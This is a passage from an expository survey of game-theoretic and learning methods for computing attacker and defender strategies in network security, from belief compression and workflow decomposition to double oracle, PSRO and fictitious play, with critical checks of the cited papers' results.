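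Horák and colleagues replace this belief with one number per node, the probability that the intruder holds it, so the largest network needs 17 numbers. This loses information. If two nodes each have a probability of 0.5, the intruder may hold both or neither, or always exactly one. The solver lets the attacker choose whichever full belief fits the numbers and is worst for the defender, so the computed value is never too high for the defender, though it may be too low.

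On small networks, the original algorithm was competitive with the compact version and sometimes faster. On a computer with 32 gigabytes of memory, it ran out of memory on half of the random networks with 11 nodes. The compact version needed less than one gigabyte even on the hardest networks with 17 nodes, and it was orders of magnitude faster on larger networks. On 100 random networks of each size from five to ten nodes, the compact version lost at most 1% of the game's value. The loss was not measured on larger networks, because the original algorithm could not solve them reliably enough for a comparison.

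The compact version avoids the exponential number of states, but its linear program still has a variable for every route, so the number of actions remains exponential. In random networks like theirs, which contain about half of all possible links, the average number of routes grows by a factor of about 1.7 with each extra node. With 17 nodes, there are about 2,600 routes from the entry point alone.

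The game also has no discounting, which the 2017 convergence proof requires. Horák and colleagues expect the algorithm to converge anyway, because the intruder eventually holds every node and the game ends. *Solving Partially Observable Stochastic Shortest-Path Games* gives a search algorithm for a related class of games without discounting, in which the uninformed player incurs a loss at every step until it reaches a target, like a defender trying to find and evict an intruder.

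### When the hidden fact is who the user is

In the games above, the defender knows that there is an intruder but not where. In Huang and Zhu's model, the defender sees where the user is but not whether the user is an intruder or an employee. The user does not know whether the defender is sophisticated or primitive. Game theorists call such a private fact a player's type, and a game with private types a Bayesian game. Here the types never change, and both players see each other's actions one period late. Each player can therefore work out what the other would believe for each type the other might have, which avoids an endless nesting of beliefs about beliefs.

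Backward induction is difficult here because strategies and beliefs depend on each other. It computes strategies from the last period to the first, which requires the players' beliefs. But a player updates its belief from the first period to the last, using the other player's strategy.

An invented example shows how the defender's beliefs and the intruder's behavior depend on each other. One account in ten belongs to an intruder. Employees use an encrypted tunnel 20% of the time, and an intruder would like to use one all the time. The defender restricts an account if it thinks the chance that it belongs to an intruder is above 20%, and an intruder would rather do without the tunnel than be restricted.

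If the intruder always uses the tunnel, an account that uses it belongs to an intruder with probability 0.10/(0.10 + 0.18), or 36%, so the defender restricts it. An intruder who expects this avoids the tunnel. Then only employees use it, so the defender stops restricting such accounts, and the intruder goes back to using it. The beliefs and strategies are consistent only if the intruder uses the tunnel 45% of the time. An account that uses the tunnel then belongs to an intruder with probability 20%, which makes the defender indifferent between restricting it and leaving it alone. The defender restricts such accounts just often enough to make the intruder indifferent between using the tunnel and avoiding it.

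Huang and Zhu look for a perfect Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which strategies and beliefs are consistent in this way. Their algorithm starts with guessed beliefs, computes strategies by backward induction, updates the beliefs with those strategies, and repeats. It stops when neither player can gain more than a chosen amount by deviating, or after a set number of rounds. They report that it converged quickly in their case study, but they do not prove that it always will. In the tunnel example, it could alternate between 36% and 0 forever.

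The case study is a simulated chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman process, which is a benchmark for industrial control. The game has three phases, each lasting one period. First the user emails employees, managers or fake staff profiles, while the defender trains employees, managers or nobody. Next the user may try to gain higher privileges, and the defender permits or restricts this. Finally the user sends encrypted or unencrypted commands to the plant's sensors, and the defender monitors all or only some of them. An intruder wants to reduce the plant's earnings by falsifying sensor readings without setting off an alarm.

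The defender does better when it uses its beliefs in the early phases. As the defender's prior suspicion rises, the intruder less often reaches the high privilege levels that allow the most damage in the last phase. Updating beliefs helps most when the prior is badly wrong. Huang and Zhu conclude that defense in the last phase is usually too late against a well-prepared attacker.

A sophisticated defender earned up to 56% more than a primitive one. Preventing the attacker from gathering useful information beforehand raised the defender's payoff by up to 41% and cut the attacker's by up to 38%. The defender did best when both the user's type and the defender's type were known. Hiding the user's type cost a sophisticated defender up to $55,570. Deceiving the user by hiding the defender's type as well reduced this loss to $35,570 (a 36% reduction, though the paper reports 64%), so deception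 only partly made up for not identifying the intruder.

Huang and Zhu chose the payoffs behind these percentages themselves, except for the plant's earnings, which they simulated. They name the choice of payoffs and actions as the main difficulty of their approach, so the direction of the effects is more informative than their size.

### Private types and a defender who leads

*Stochastic Stackelberg games* (Vasal, 2020) makes the defender the leader and lets both players' types change over time. Each player sees its own type and all past actions. In a game with two actions and two types per player, a player can face about 268 million histories by the tenth period. A strategy must specify what to do after each one, so the number of strategies is doubly exponential in the number of periods.

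Vasal's method summarizes the public history in a common belief, which both players can compute. The belief gives the probabilities of each player's current type based only on past actions. In each period, a player's strategy is then a rule that sets the probability of each action from the common belief and the player's current type. This works because each player's next type depends only on its own current type and the public actions, so the actions are enough to update the belief.

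The backward pass starts in the last period. For every common belief, it looks for an attacker's rule that is a best response to the defender's rule, and a defender's rule that is best given how the attacker would respond. This is a fixed-point problem, because the next belief depends on the rules that the players are choosing now. The solver records the value for each belief and type, then moves back one period. A forward pass then follows the beliefs during actual play and looks up the rules. Huang and Zhu's algorithm has to alternate between the two passes, but this method doesn't, because beliefs are part of the input to its backward pass.

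The number of fixed-point problems grows linearly with the number of periods, but each period has one problem for every belief. Beliefs are continuous, so in practice a solver needs a grid. If each player has two types and the grid uses steps of 1%, there are 10,201 beliefs per period. If one player has ten types, the same grid has more than four trillion beliefs for that player alone. Vasal's example has two attacker types, one defender type and two actions per player, which is too small to test how the amount of computation grows. The fixed-point problem may also have no solution for some beliefs.

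The method computes what Vasal calls a Markov perfect Stackelberg equilibrium, which requires the defender's strategy to be the best commitment from every possible history, not just from the start. In the backup example with a legal fee, no strategy meets this requirement, because the threat that is best at the start is no longer best after a wipe. The recursion still returns an answer, in which the defender loses 100. Vasal's proof compares the solution with strategies that change the defender's play in several periods at once, but it computes the attacker's response to each period's change separately, so it leaves out the effect of a threat about later periods.

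The recursion therefore computes a feedback Stackelberg solution over beliefs. The doubly exponential computation is needed for a different problem, finding the best commitment to a whole strategy, which can give the defender a much higher payoff.

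## When can the game be split or compressed into smaller ones?

Exact methods compute a value for every combination of conditions in a network, even if many combinations are alike and many machines have little to do with each other. A modeller who can show that the game has such a regularity needs far fewer values. The savings and the errors depend on the regularity:

| Method | What must hold | What it saves | Error |
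|---|---|---|---|
| Merging states | Some states offer the same moves, chances and payoffs | One value per group of states | None |
| Splitting by workflow and node | Nodes do not affect each other | Cost grows linearly with the number of nodes | None if the condition holds, unknown if not |
| Threshold policies | Every response evicts the intruder, and more alerts always mean more danger | A few numbers per node instead of a value for every belief | Unmeasured for the simplified thresholds used in practice |
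| Low-rank compression | The value depends on few combinations of the variables | About $nr^2$ steps instead of $n^2$ | 2.3% of utility in one simulated test |
| Bounds | None beyond the basic rules of probability | One value per machine instead of one per set of machines | A known range, sometimes a wide one |

### Merging states that behave alike

Two states are equivalent if the players have the same actions in both, and each pair of actions gives the same payoffs and leads to each group of equivalent states with the same probability. Computer scientists call this relation a bisimulation. A solver can replace each group with a single state without changing any state's value.

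Compression reduces the number of states most when many machines are interchangeable. Suppose a company has twenty identical workstations, and each is undiscovered by the intruder, discovered, or compromised. That gives about 3.5 billion combinations. If it doesn't matter which workstations are in which condition, the solver only needs to know how many are in each, which leaves 231 states. If one workstation holds an administrator's password, the solver has to track it separately, and the number of states rises to 630.

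Zhang, Jiang and Ding (2015), in *Modelling and Analysis of Network Security*, merge equivalent states in Lye and Wing's model of a small network. The file server and the workstation play the same role in that model, so it makes no difference which one the attacker takes over or steals data from. Merging three pairs of states reduces the total from 18 to 15.

They then group the states that can lead back to each other and solve the groups in reverse order, using value iteration only inside a group. Backward induction can therefore handle a game with loops. The grouping saves little computation in Lye and Wing's network, because repairs lead back to normal operation from nearly every state, so 14 of the 15 states form one group.

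The program took 2.8 seconds to build the model and 3.7 seconds to find its equilibria. Zhang and colleagues say these times cannot be compared with the original ones because the machines differ. The games also differ, since here the defender sees each attack before responding. When an attack can either succeed or fail, the solver wrongly scores the two outcomes separately and picks one instead of adding them. Its equilibria are therefore unreliable, but this does not affect the merging step.

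Exact equivalence is rare in real networks because servers rarely hold exactly the same data. A modeller can still merge states whose payoffs differ only slightly. In a zero-sum game, if merging changes each payoff by at most $\varepsilon$ per period, it changes each state's value by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a payoff error of 1 per period can change a state's value by as much as 10.

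### Splitting the network into workflows

Hammar and Stadler look for parts of the network that do not affect each other. A workflow is a set of services that work together, such as a load balancer that passes requests to a web server, which queries a database. Each workflow forms a tree whose root is the gateway, where clients and intruders enter.

On each node the intruder can scan, guess passwords or run an exploit, and the defender sees how many alerts the node raises. In every period the defender earns points for working nodes and loses points for compromised ones and for its own responses. The intruder's payoff is the negative of the defender's, so the defender's equilibrium strategy is also its best commitment.

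The test network has 64 nodes and six zones, two of which stand for "shut down" and "redirected to a decoy network". Each node has 18 possible states, so the whole network has about $10^{80}$ states. If the solver could treat each node as a separate game, it would solve 64 games with 18 states each.

They prove that the game splits into one independent game per workflow if four conditions hold:

- Apart from the gateway, every node belongs to exactly one workflow.
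- A node's next state depends only on its current state and on what the players do to that node.
- The alerts on a node depend only on the state of that node.
- The total payoff is a sum with a separate term for each workflow.

A player who responds optimally in every workflow then also responds optimally in the whole network, and the workflows can be solved in parallel.

### Splitting a workflow into nodes

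The nodes of one workflow still share a payoff. Each node earns one point for every active node in its subtree, including itself. With a load balancer, a web server and a database in a row, the three nodes earn 3, 2 and 1 points, 6 in total. If the defender shuts down the database, the total falls to 3, because each node loses a point.

The proof regroups the same points by giving each active node one point for itself and one for every node above it. The load balancer then contributes 1 point, the web server 2 and the database 3, for the same total of 6. Each node's contribution now depends only on whether that node is active, so the defender can decide about each node separately.

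The nodes can be treated as separate games only if shutting down one leaves the others active. In the example, the penalty for shutting down the load balancer is only 1 point, although clients could then no longer reach the web server or the database. A more realistic model would count these two as inactive, but then the penalty for shutting down the web server would depend on whether the load balancer was running, and the nodes would no longer be separate games. The settings listed for the experiments appear to use this more realistic model, counting the nodes that the gateway can still reach, so they would not fit the proof.

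### Which response to take, and when

Even the game for a single node is hard to solve exactly, because the defender does not know whether the intruder has discovered or compromised the node. Hammar and Stadler therefore separate the choice of response from its timing.

If every response removes the intruder and makes it start again from nothing, all responses have the same effect on the intruder. The best response then depends only on the node's current zone and the cost of each response, so the defender can choose it without a belief about the intruder. This leaves a Markov decision process with six states, which value iteration solves quickly.

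This leaves an optimal stopping problem, in which the defender decides in each period whether to wait or act. While the defender waits, an undiscovered node becomes discovered with probability $p$ per period, and a discovered one becomes compromised with probability $q$. Acting returns the node to undiscovered, and the problem starts again.

In the earlier example of a host that is either clean or compromised, the best policy was to wipe it once the probability of compromise passed 0.25. With three conditions, a belief has two free numbers, so the threshold is a curve instead of a point. The defender waits on one side of this curve, which Hammar and Stadler call a switching curve, and acts on the other.

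The proof requires that more alerts always indicate a worse state. More precisely, for any two alert counts, the odds of the higher one against the lower one must not fall as the intruder progresses. Of about 250 billion inequalities of this kind checked on measured alerts, almost all held. The requirement would fail against an intruder who switches off logging, because an absence of alerts from a machine that normally produces many would then be a bad sign.

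In practice they replace the curve with a straight line. The defender acts if

$$b_{\text{discovered}} + \theta_1\, b_{\text{compromised}} > \theta_2$$

where the $b$ are its beliefs. Take $\theta_1 = 3$ and $\theta_2 = 0.9$ as an example. A defender who thinks a node is discovered with probability 0.3 and compromised with probability 0.1 gets 0.6 and waits. If the probability of compromise rises to 0.25, the sum is 1.05 and it acts. The solver only has to find two numbers for each zone, instead of a value for every belief.

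The separation fails if some responses clean a machine more thoroughly than others. Moving an infected virtual machine to another zone, for example, may move the infection with it. If a defender can either block traffic, which causes minor disruption, or rebuild the machine, which causes major disruption, it might block at moderate suspicion and rebuild at high suspicion. Its choice of response would then also depend on its belief.

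### Learning the equilibrium by fictitious play

These results describe the defender's best response to a fixed attacker, not an equilibrium. Alternating best responses may never converge. For example, if the defender always inspects the server attacked last, the intruder always attacks the other one, and both keep switching. In fictitious play, each player instead responds to the average of the opponent's past strategies. In this example, both averages then approach the equilibrium, an even split between the two servers.

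Hammar and Stadler call their version Decompositional Fictitious Self-Play, which the thesis, *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems*, shortens to DFP. It repeats these steps:

1. For every node, and for both players in parallel, it computes a best response to the opponent's current average strategy. The defender's comes from value iteration and a search for good thresholds. The attacker's comes from PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a strategy by trial and error in simulation.
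2. It combines the responses for the individual nodes into one strategy for the whole network.
3. It mixes this strategy into the player's average.
4. It estimates exploitability, the gain available to an opponent who responds optimally, and stops once this is small.

Fictitious play converges to an equilibrium in zero-sum games if the best responses are exact. Here they are approximate, so the guarantee does not strictly apply. The exploitability estimate also relies on approximate best responses, so a stronger attacker could find weaknesses it misses.

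### How it did against the baselines

To test the strategies, Hammar and Stadler built a digital twin, an emulated copy of the 64-node network with real services, simulated clients, an intrusion detection system and scripts that run real exploits. They recorded alerts for 10,000 periods of 30 seconds, about three and a half days, and used them to set the alert probabilities in a faster simulator. Most periods produced a priority-weighted count of up to 300 alerts per node, with or without an intruder, but higher counts were common only during intrusions.

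The defender was first trained against an attacker with a fixed strategy. When the game was fully split into nodes, the defender performed nearly as well as one who knew the attacker's actions in advance. It did not reach that level in the time allowed when the game was split only into workflows or not split at all. Searching for thresholds was also much faster than letting PPO learn the defender's strategy without them.

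When both the attacker and the defender learned, exploitability fell to a small value in the simulator and on the twin. Two simple defenders, one that acted at random and one that shut down a node at any alert, did worse as the attacker improved, while the trained defender got better. Neural Fictitious Self-Play, which does not split the game, made little progress in the same time.

Part of that difference comes from hardware, because only the split version can use many processors at once. The paper shows its main results as learning curves, so the size of the difference is hard to state precisely. The simulator's alert probabilities came from the twin, so the good agreement between the two is also less independent than it looks.

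### Where the nodes are not independent

Requiring a node's next state to depend only on that node rules out lateral movement. In the model, an intruder can scan and attack the database directly, with the same chance of success whether or not they control the web server in front of it. The campaign still has stages, but each node goes through them independently of the others.

Shared credentials break the condition. At the water utility that CISA's red team attacked, one password in a text file led to control of the whole domain. Suppose a defender loses 3 by leaving an intruder on a server until the next check and 5 by resetting the server. A defender who considers each server separately will wait. But if ten servers share an administrator's password, the defender may lose 30 by waiting. The theorem gives no bound on such errors.

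Alerts on different nodes can also be related. If an intruder steals a password on one server and uses it on another, an alert on the first is evidence about the second. A defender who keeps a separate belief for each node ignores that evidence, and may leave the second server alone until it raises its own alert.

The test network violates the condition that each node serves one workflow. Its ten workflows have 96 positions, filled by only 64 nodes. The gateway may belong to all ten workflows, but that would explain only part of the overlap. Two switches each serve six workflows, and one administration server serves two. If the solver gives each workflow its own copy of a shared switch, its solution may shut down one copy and keep another running.

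A modeller can repair this by treating nodes that depend on each other as a single unit. The solving time then grows exponentially with the size of the largest unit, not of the network. With 18 states per node, a unit of three nodes has 5,832 states, one of five has about 1.9 million, and one of ten has about 3.6 trillion. This is feasible for a few servers that share a password. It doesn't help in a network where one domain administrator can log in everywhere, because all the nodes belong to the same unit.

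### Compressing the value function

In an industrial plant or a power grid, everything may depend on everything else, but the players may still have only a few ways to influence it. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamical low-rank equilibrium computation for stochastic games between advanced persistent threats*, study a zero-sum game on such a system. The state is a list of $n$ continuous quantities, such as the voltages in a grid. It changes according to

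$$x_{t+1} = f_0(x_t) + B_a(x_t)\,a_t + B_d(x_t)\,d_t + w_t$$

where $f_0$ describes how the system behaves on its own and $w_t$ is random noise. The attacker sets the strength $a_t$ of its interference on a few channels, such as the controllers it has broken into. The defender likewise sets $d_t$ on the few components that it can reconfigure in one period. Both act at the same time and see the whole state.

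A solver cannot list every state when states are continuous, so it approximates the value function with a neural network that has one hidden layer, $V(x) = w^\top \phi(Wx)$. Here $\phi$ is a simple nonlinear function and $W$ is a weight matrix of about $n \times n$, where $n$ is the number of state variables. With 1,000 variables, $W$ has about a million entries. Tian and colleagues replace $W$ with a matrix of low rank $r$, written as a product of much smaller matrices. With rank 5, the value depends on only five weighted sums of the 1,000 variables.

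The useful sums change as the values improve, so the solver cannot fix them at the start. In each round it does the following:

1. It samples states and solves the stage game in each, using the current value function for the future.
2. It doubles the number of weighted sums from $r$ to $2r$, adding those that would reduce the current error fastest.
3. It trains the small matrix that combines these sums, which has only $2r \times 2r$ entries.
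4. It keeps the $r$ most important directions and drops the rest.

When they left out the doubling, the error stopped falling at a high level. When they left out the final cut, training became unstable.

One round takes about $nr^2$ steps, compared with $n^2$ for the full network, so the theoretical speedup is $n/r^2$, or a factor of 20 with 2,000 variables and rank 10. In measurements, the method used 12 times fewer arithmetic operations but ran only 4 times faster. Below about 500 variables it saved nothing, and at 100 it needed more operations than the full network.

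With 1,000 variables and rank 5, the method removed 94% of the parameters and lost 2.3% of the utility. The 94% does not match the paper's own formula, which gives a cut of 99%, from 1,001,000 parameters to 11,025. The 2.3% loss is relative to the full network, which is itself an approximation. By the paper's estimate, the full network's values are off by about 0.43, thirteen times the 0.033 that compression to rank 5 adds in a separate test.

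The reason the compression works is less clear. In the test, the attacker has three channels, the defender has five, and the payoff depends on five indicators, for a total of 13. But the trained full network used about 202 independent directions, all of similar importance. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not show that having few channels makes the value function compressible. It shows only that the loss is small if the full network's remaining directions are small. The test may also be easy, because it keeps every voltage within 5% of its normal level, and the value may not vary much over that range.

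They also prove that the values converge to within some distance of the true ones. In the test, the guaranteed distance was about 3,000 and the measured distance was about 2. The guarantee is so loose partly because it depends on the number of sample points needed to cover the whole state space, which grows exponentially with $n$.

All the tests used a simulated power grid with at most 2,000 variables, and both players could see every variable. The number of channels is also fixed for the whole game, whereas an intruder in an office network gains channels because every stolen password opens more machines. The method therefore suits the last phase of a campaign, when the intruder is already manipulating physical equipment, better than it suits the earlier lateral movement.

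### Bounding the value from above and below

Sometimes a defender can make a good decision without the exact value. In Huang and Zhu's honeypot model, the value is at least the largest of the intruder's chances from the separate machines and at most their sum.

The upper bound is close to the true probability if each route has a small chance of success and the routes don't overlap. If two independent routes each have a 1% chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1.99%, and the bound is 2%. The bound becomes useless when the chances are large. For five machines at 0.3 each, the sum is 1.5, but a probability can never exceed 1. The solver also applies the bound in every period, so the errors accumulate over a long campaign.

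Huang and Zhu call the honeypot policy that minimizes the upper bound conservative and the one that minimizes the lower bound risky. In their model, the defender monitors at most one randomly chosen honeypot link per period. It wants to protect the target while avoiding disruption to real connections, limiting the overhead of moving the honeypot and remaining unpredictable.

The conservative policy guarantees that the intruder's true chance of success does not exceed the upper bound. The risky policy has only a lower bound, which may be 5% when the true chance is 40%. A cautious defender would therefore use the lower bound mainly to see how much worse the conservative policy might be than the optimal one.

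To compute either policy, the solver starts with any probabilities for the links, calculates the bound for each machine, and holds those bounds fixed while it finds better probabilities. It repeats the last two steps until the probabilities hardly change.

The defender can also use the bounds to choose between two policies without computing exact values. If the intruder succeeds with probability between 2% and 5% under one and between 8% and 20% under the other, the first is better. If the ranges overlap, the defender has to narrow them. The search algorithm of Horák and colleagues can do this for hidden states, but Huang and Zhu's bounds have a fixed width, so a defender who needs more precision has to use another method.

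## What can search and learning achieve when the states cannot be listed?

A modeller can simulate a network even when it has far too many states to list. Given the current state and both players' actions, a simulator draws the next state at random, without a table of all the other states. The methods below use such a simulator to plan a few periods ahead, build up a small set of good strategies, or train both players against each other.

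### Looking a few periods ahead

Limited lookahead applies backward induction to only the next $\ell$ periods. The defender estimates the value of each situation that could arise at the cut-off, works back to the present, plays the resulting action, and repeats the calculation in the next period. In a common version called rollout, the estimate is the value of a simple base strategy, which can be measured by playing it many times in the simulator.

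In the three-layer network with two layers passed and two periods left, if the defender always watches route 1, the attacker can try route 2 twice and succeeds with probability 0.75. With one period left, the attacker succeeds against the same base strategy with probability 0.5. A defender who plans one period ahead using this 0.5 as an estimate watches route 1 with probability 0.59. If the defender plans again in the last period, the attacker succeeds with probability 0.475, close to the 0.462 under full backward induction. The estimate was too high by 0.12, but using it raises the attacker's chance of success by only 0.013, because many attempts end before the attacker reaches the cut-off.

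Hammar, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures*, use rollout in a zero-sum game in which only the defender is uncertain. The state is the number of compromised servers. In each period the attacker tries to take another server or waits, and the defender recovers all servers or waits. The defender predicts the attacker's strategy and then picks the actions that minimize

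$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{j=0}^{\ell-1} \gamma^j c_{t+j} + \gamma^{\ell}\, \bar J(b_{t+\ell})\Bigr]$$

where $c$ is the cost in each period and $\bar J$ the base strategy's estimated cost from the belief at the cut-off.

Hammar and colleagues prove that rollout is never worse than the base strategy, provided the model and the prediction of the attacker are correct. They also bound rollout's distance from the best response to that attacker by $2\gamma^\ell/(1-\gamma)$ times the base strategy's distance. At $\gamma = 0.9$ this factor is 18 for one period of lookahead and drops below 1 only at 29 periods, so for short lookahead the bound guarantees almost nothing. But with two actions and ten possible alert levels, each extra period multiplies the number of cases by 20, which gives 8,000 cases for three periods and 64 million for six. For large games, Hammar and colleagues therefore average over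 random samples instead of all cases.

### Planning with a wrong model

In 2017, security researchers at first mistook the NotPetya malware for a version of the Petya ransomware. Many organizations prepared for extortion, but the attackers wanted destruction. A defender whose model contains such a mistake will plan for the wrong campaign.

Hammar and colleagues let the defender spread its belief over several possible models, none of which has to be correct. In each period, the defender

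1. updates the probability of each model from the latest alerts and draws one model at random,
2. predicts the attacker's strategy by rollout, including a guess at how far ahead the attacker plans,
3. computes its own action by rollout, as if the model were true.

Hammar and colleagues prove that if the real system stops changing, the probabilities settle on the models that best fit the observations. The best-fitting model can still be wrong. If the defender considers only alert rates of 60% and 90% during an attack, and the true rate is 70%, it becomes certain of 60% and plans with the wrong rate. They do not prove that play converges, only that if it does, each player is responding to the other under its own best-fitting model.

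They tested the method on an emulated network of 64 servers with ten types of attack. It blocked a larger share of attacks than Snort, a widely used intrusion detection and prevention system, and let more client requests through. It also adapted when the traffic changed.

Two systems use a language model to help plan responses to attacks. In *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026), the model estimates the attacker's tactics from the logs, proposes several responses, predicts the consequences of each and picks the best. It revises its estimate when new alerts differ from its predictions. *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (2026) reports better results than leading general-purpose language models in three attack scenarios, but planning became less effective when the inferred attack was wrong, and simulating each plan took a lot of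 computation. Both systems plan a response to an inferred attack, with the defender as the only decision maker, so their results don't show how well they would work against an intruder who studies them.

### Growing a small set of strategies

Double oracle treats a complete strategy as a single choice. The full list of strategies is far too long to write down, but an equilibrium may use only a few of them. The method finds these as follows:

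1. It starts with one or a few strategies for each player and estimates the payoff of every pair by simulation.
2. It finds a Nash equilibrium of this small table.
3. For each player, it looks for the best response in the whole game to the opponent's equilibrium mix.
4. It adds the new strategies to the table and repeats. It stops when neither player's best response beats its current mix.

Suppose an intruder can attack one of a thousand servers and gains its value unless the defender is watching it. Server A is worth 10, server B is worth 8, and no other server is worth more than 4. If the table starts with "watch A" and "attack A", the intruder's best response is to attack B. The defender then adds "watch B". In the new table's equilibrium, the defender watches A with probability 5/9 and B with probability 4/9, and the intruder expects to gain 4.44 by attacking either one. No other server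 is worth that much, so the method stops after solving three small tables, with two strategies per player.

With exact best responses and finitely many strategies, double oracle always ends at an equilibrium of the full game, because it stops only when neither player can do better with any strategy in that game. In bad cases, it may have to add nearly every strategy first.

For a network, step 3 is too hard to solve exactly, so policy-space response oracles (PSRO) use reinforcement learning instead. While the opponent's mix of strategies is fixed, a player faces a single-player problem and can train a neural network on it by trial and error in the simulator. This weakens the guarantee, because the method also stops when a better strategy exists but training fails to find it.

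### A network of ten thousand devices

*CyGym* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2025) simulates a game between an attacker and a defender on a computer network. The attacker probes devices and runs exploits taken from the US government's vulnerability database. The defender can run anomaly detectors, save and restore devices, change their configuration, or cut links. The defender does not see which devices the attacker holds, and the attacker does not know how devices are configured until it probes them. The defender earns a reward for the ordinary work that devices complete, so needless resets lower its reward. In a case study of Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored campaign against US infrastructure, the equilibrium strategies of both players tended to do better than simple rules.

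On this simulator, the best-response step becomes slow as the network grows, because the learner considers actions on every device. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* adds a small neural network, called a meta-controller, that chooses a few devices for the learner to consider. The combined method is MetaDOAR. It works in three steps:

1. The meta-controller scores each device from its number of connections, whether it is visible, whether the attacker owns it, and a summary of what the player currently observes. It keeps the devices with the highest scores, one in a network of 10 and four in a network of 10,000.
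2. The learner proposes actions on these devices only, and a second network, the critic, estimates the long-run payoff of each.
3. A cache stores the critic's estimates for reuse in similar situations. It drops those for a device when that device or a neighbor changes.

The meta-controller learns by predicting rewards from the scores of the chosen devices, so a device that often appears in successful moves gets a higher score.

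The tests used the Volt Typhoon scenario, with episodes of 100 periods, 40% of devices compromised at the start and 10 to 15 rounds of double oracle. The baselines were DOAR, which is the same learner without the meta-controller, two standard multi-agent versions of PPO (IPPO and MAPPO), and three hierarchical methods. The table gives the average payoff per device at the computed equilibrium:

| Devices | MetaDOAR | DOAR | IPPO | MAPPO | HAGS | HMARL-Expert | HMARL-Meta |
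|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.52 | 24.88 | 36.22 | 1.17 | 0.03 | −0.03 | 50.01 |
| 50 | 2.97 | 0.008 | 2.00 | 2.27 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 1.50 | 0.996 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.140 | 0.070 | 0.060 | 0.058 | 0.070 | 0.021 | 0.020 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.007 |

MetaDOAR scores highest at every network size, but each figure comes from only two runs. With 10 devices, the margins of error are about 25 points, so its lead over HMARL-Meta is not meaningful. At 1,000 devices the lead is clear, at 0.140 ± 0.007 against 0.070 ± 0.020 for the two best baselines. The computing results are stronger. Payoff calculations took one to two milliseconds and about 1.4 gigabytes of memory, and these figures changed little as the network grew, while the multi-agent baselines ran out of memory at 20,000 devices.

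MetaDOAR's payoffs, multiplied by the number of devices, come to about 150 for networks of 50 and 100 devices, 140 for 1,000 and 100 for 10,000. The players' total payoff is therefore no higher in a network two hundred times larger, possibly because each player still acts on only a handful of devices per period.

It is also unclear what a high payoff means here, because the figure averages the attacker's and the defender's payoffs. The paper defines the game as zero-sum, but this average would then always be 0, so the payoffs must be general-sum, as they are in CyGym. A higher average may therefore come from a more successful attacker. The paper does not report exploitability either, so the results show that double oracle can run on 10,000 devices, but not how close its answer is to an equilibrium.

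The paper proves that if ignoring devices loses a player at most $\Delta$ in any single decision, the total loss against a fixed opponent is at most $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$, or $100\Delta$ at the discount factor of 0.99 used in the tests. The proof assumes that the learner always picks the best of the remaining actions, and it doesn't account for errors from training or the cache. Since the meta-controller is learned, nothing limits $\Delta$ in advance.

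### Which payoffs are worth simulating

Most of the simulation time in PSRO goes into estimating the payoff table. With 14 strategies per player there are 196 pairs, and each needs many simulated campaigns because the outcome is partly random. Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, simulate a few of the pairs and predict the rest with a model trained on every earlier simulation.

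Some errors in the predicted payoffs are harmless. Whether the defender could gain by switching strategies depends only on how each of its strategies does against the attacker strategies that the equilibrium uses. A wrong payoff against an attacker strategy that is never played does not matter for the defender. If the players have $n_D$ and $n_A$ strategies and use $s_D$ and $s_A$ of them in equilibrium, only

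$$n_D s_A + n_A s_D - s_D s_A$$

entries of the table matter. In a table of 21 by 21, that is 80 of the 441 entries if each player mixes two strategies, but 360 if each mixes twelve.

They tested this on games small enough to check exactly, simulating 5% of the table in each of twelve rounds. The table gives exploitability as a share of the payoff range:

| Game | Their method | Random choice of pairs | Whole table simulated |
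|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic game in which each player mixes two strategies | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.036 |
| Colonel Blotto, dividing soldiers between battlefields | 0.082 | 0.293 | 0.045 |

Simulating the whole table took three times as many runs. It was clearly better only in Colonel Blotto, where most of the table matters.

Lanier and colleagues also tested the method on CyGym and on a new game in which the network consists of language-model agents that an attacker can subvert with hidden instructions. Their method again found the least exploitable strategies when only a few simulations were allowed. But exploitability here counts only what a player could gain by switching to another strategy in a fixed table, which has six strategies per player in CyGym and seven in the new game. An attacker using a strategy outside the table could do much better.

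### Learning by playing against each other

In self-play, both players learn by playing against each other. *ApproxED* (2023) reports that earlier equilibrium-finding methods usually cycled or diverged. Fictitious play is meant to avoid both problems.

Hammar and Stadler (2022), in *Learning Security Strategies through Game Play and Optimal Stopping*, applied it to a game much smaller than the 64-node network they studied a year later. The game is zero-sum and has three states: no intrusion, intrusion, and game over. The attacker decides when to start the intrusion and when to stop. The defender sees only alerts and can act up to seven times, in a fixed order from revoking user certificates to blocking the gateway. Each action raises the chance of ending the intrusion, but blocking the gateway also shuts out the clients.

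They prove that the players' best responses are threshold policies, under the same kind of condition on alerts as in the later work. The fewer actions the defender has left, the higher its threshold. Seven numbers therefore describe the defender's best response and fourteen the attacker's. To find them, the algorithm

1. nudges all of a player's thresholds up or down at random, simulates the game with these nudges and with their opposites, and moves towards the better result,
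2. repeats this until the player has a good response to the opponent's current strategy, then does the same for the other player,
3. adds each response to the player's collection, and lets the player draw at random from the collection in the next round.

A run of 500 rounds took about five hours on one graphics processor. Exploitability fell to a small value much faster than with Neural Fictitious Self-Play, which does not use thresholds. The learned defender improved during training, while two fixed rules, one that acted on any alert and one that followed Snort's own recommendations, did worse as the attacker learned. On an emulated network of 31 components, the strategies did almost as well as in the simulator. However, the game covers only when to respond, not which response to choose.

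This game is small enough that Hammar and Stadler could compute the opponent's best responses with dynamic programming instead of training an opponent. The low exploitability is therefore better evidence than a similar figure from a large network would be. The result still depends on the alert probabilities, which they estimated from 23,000 measured periods.

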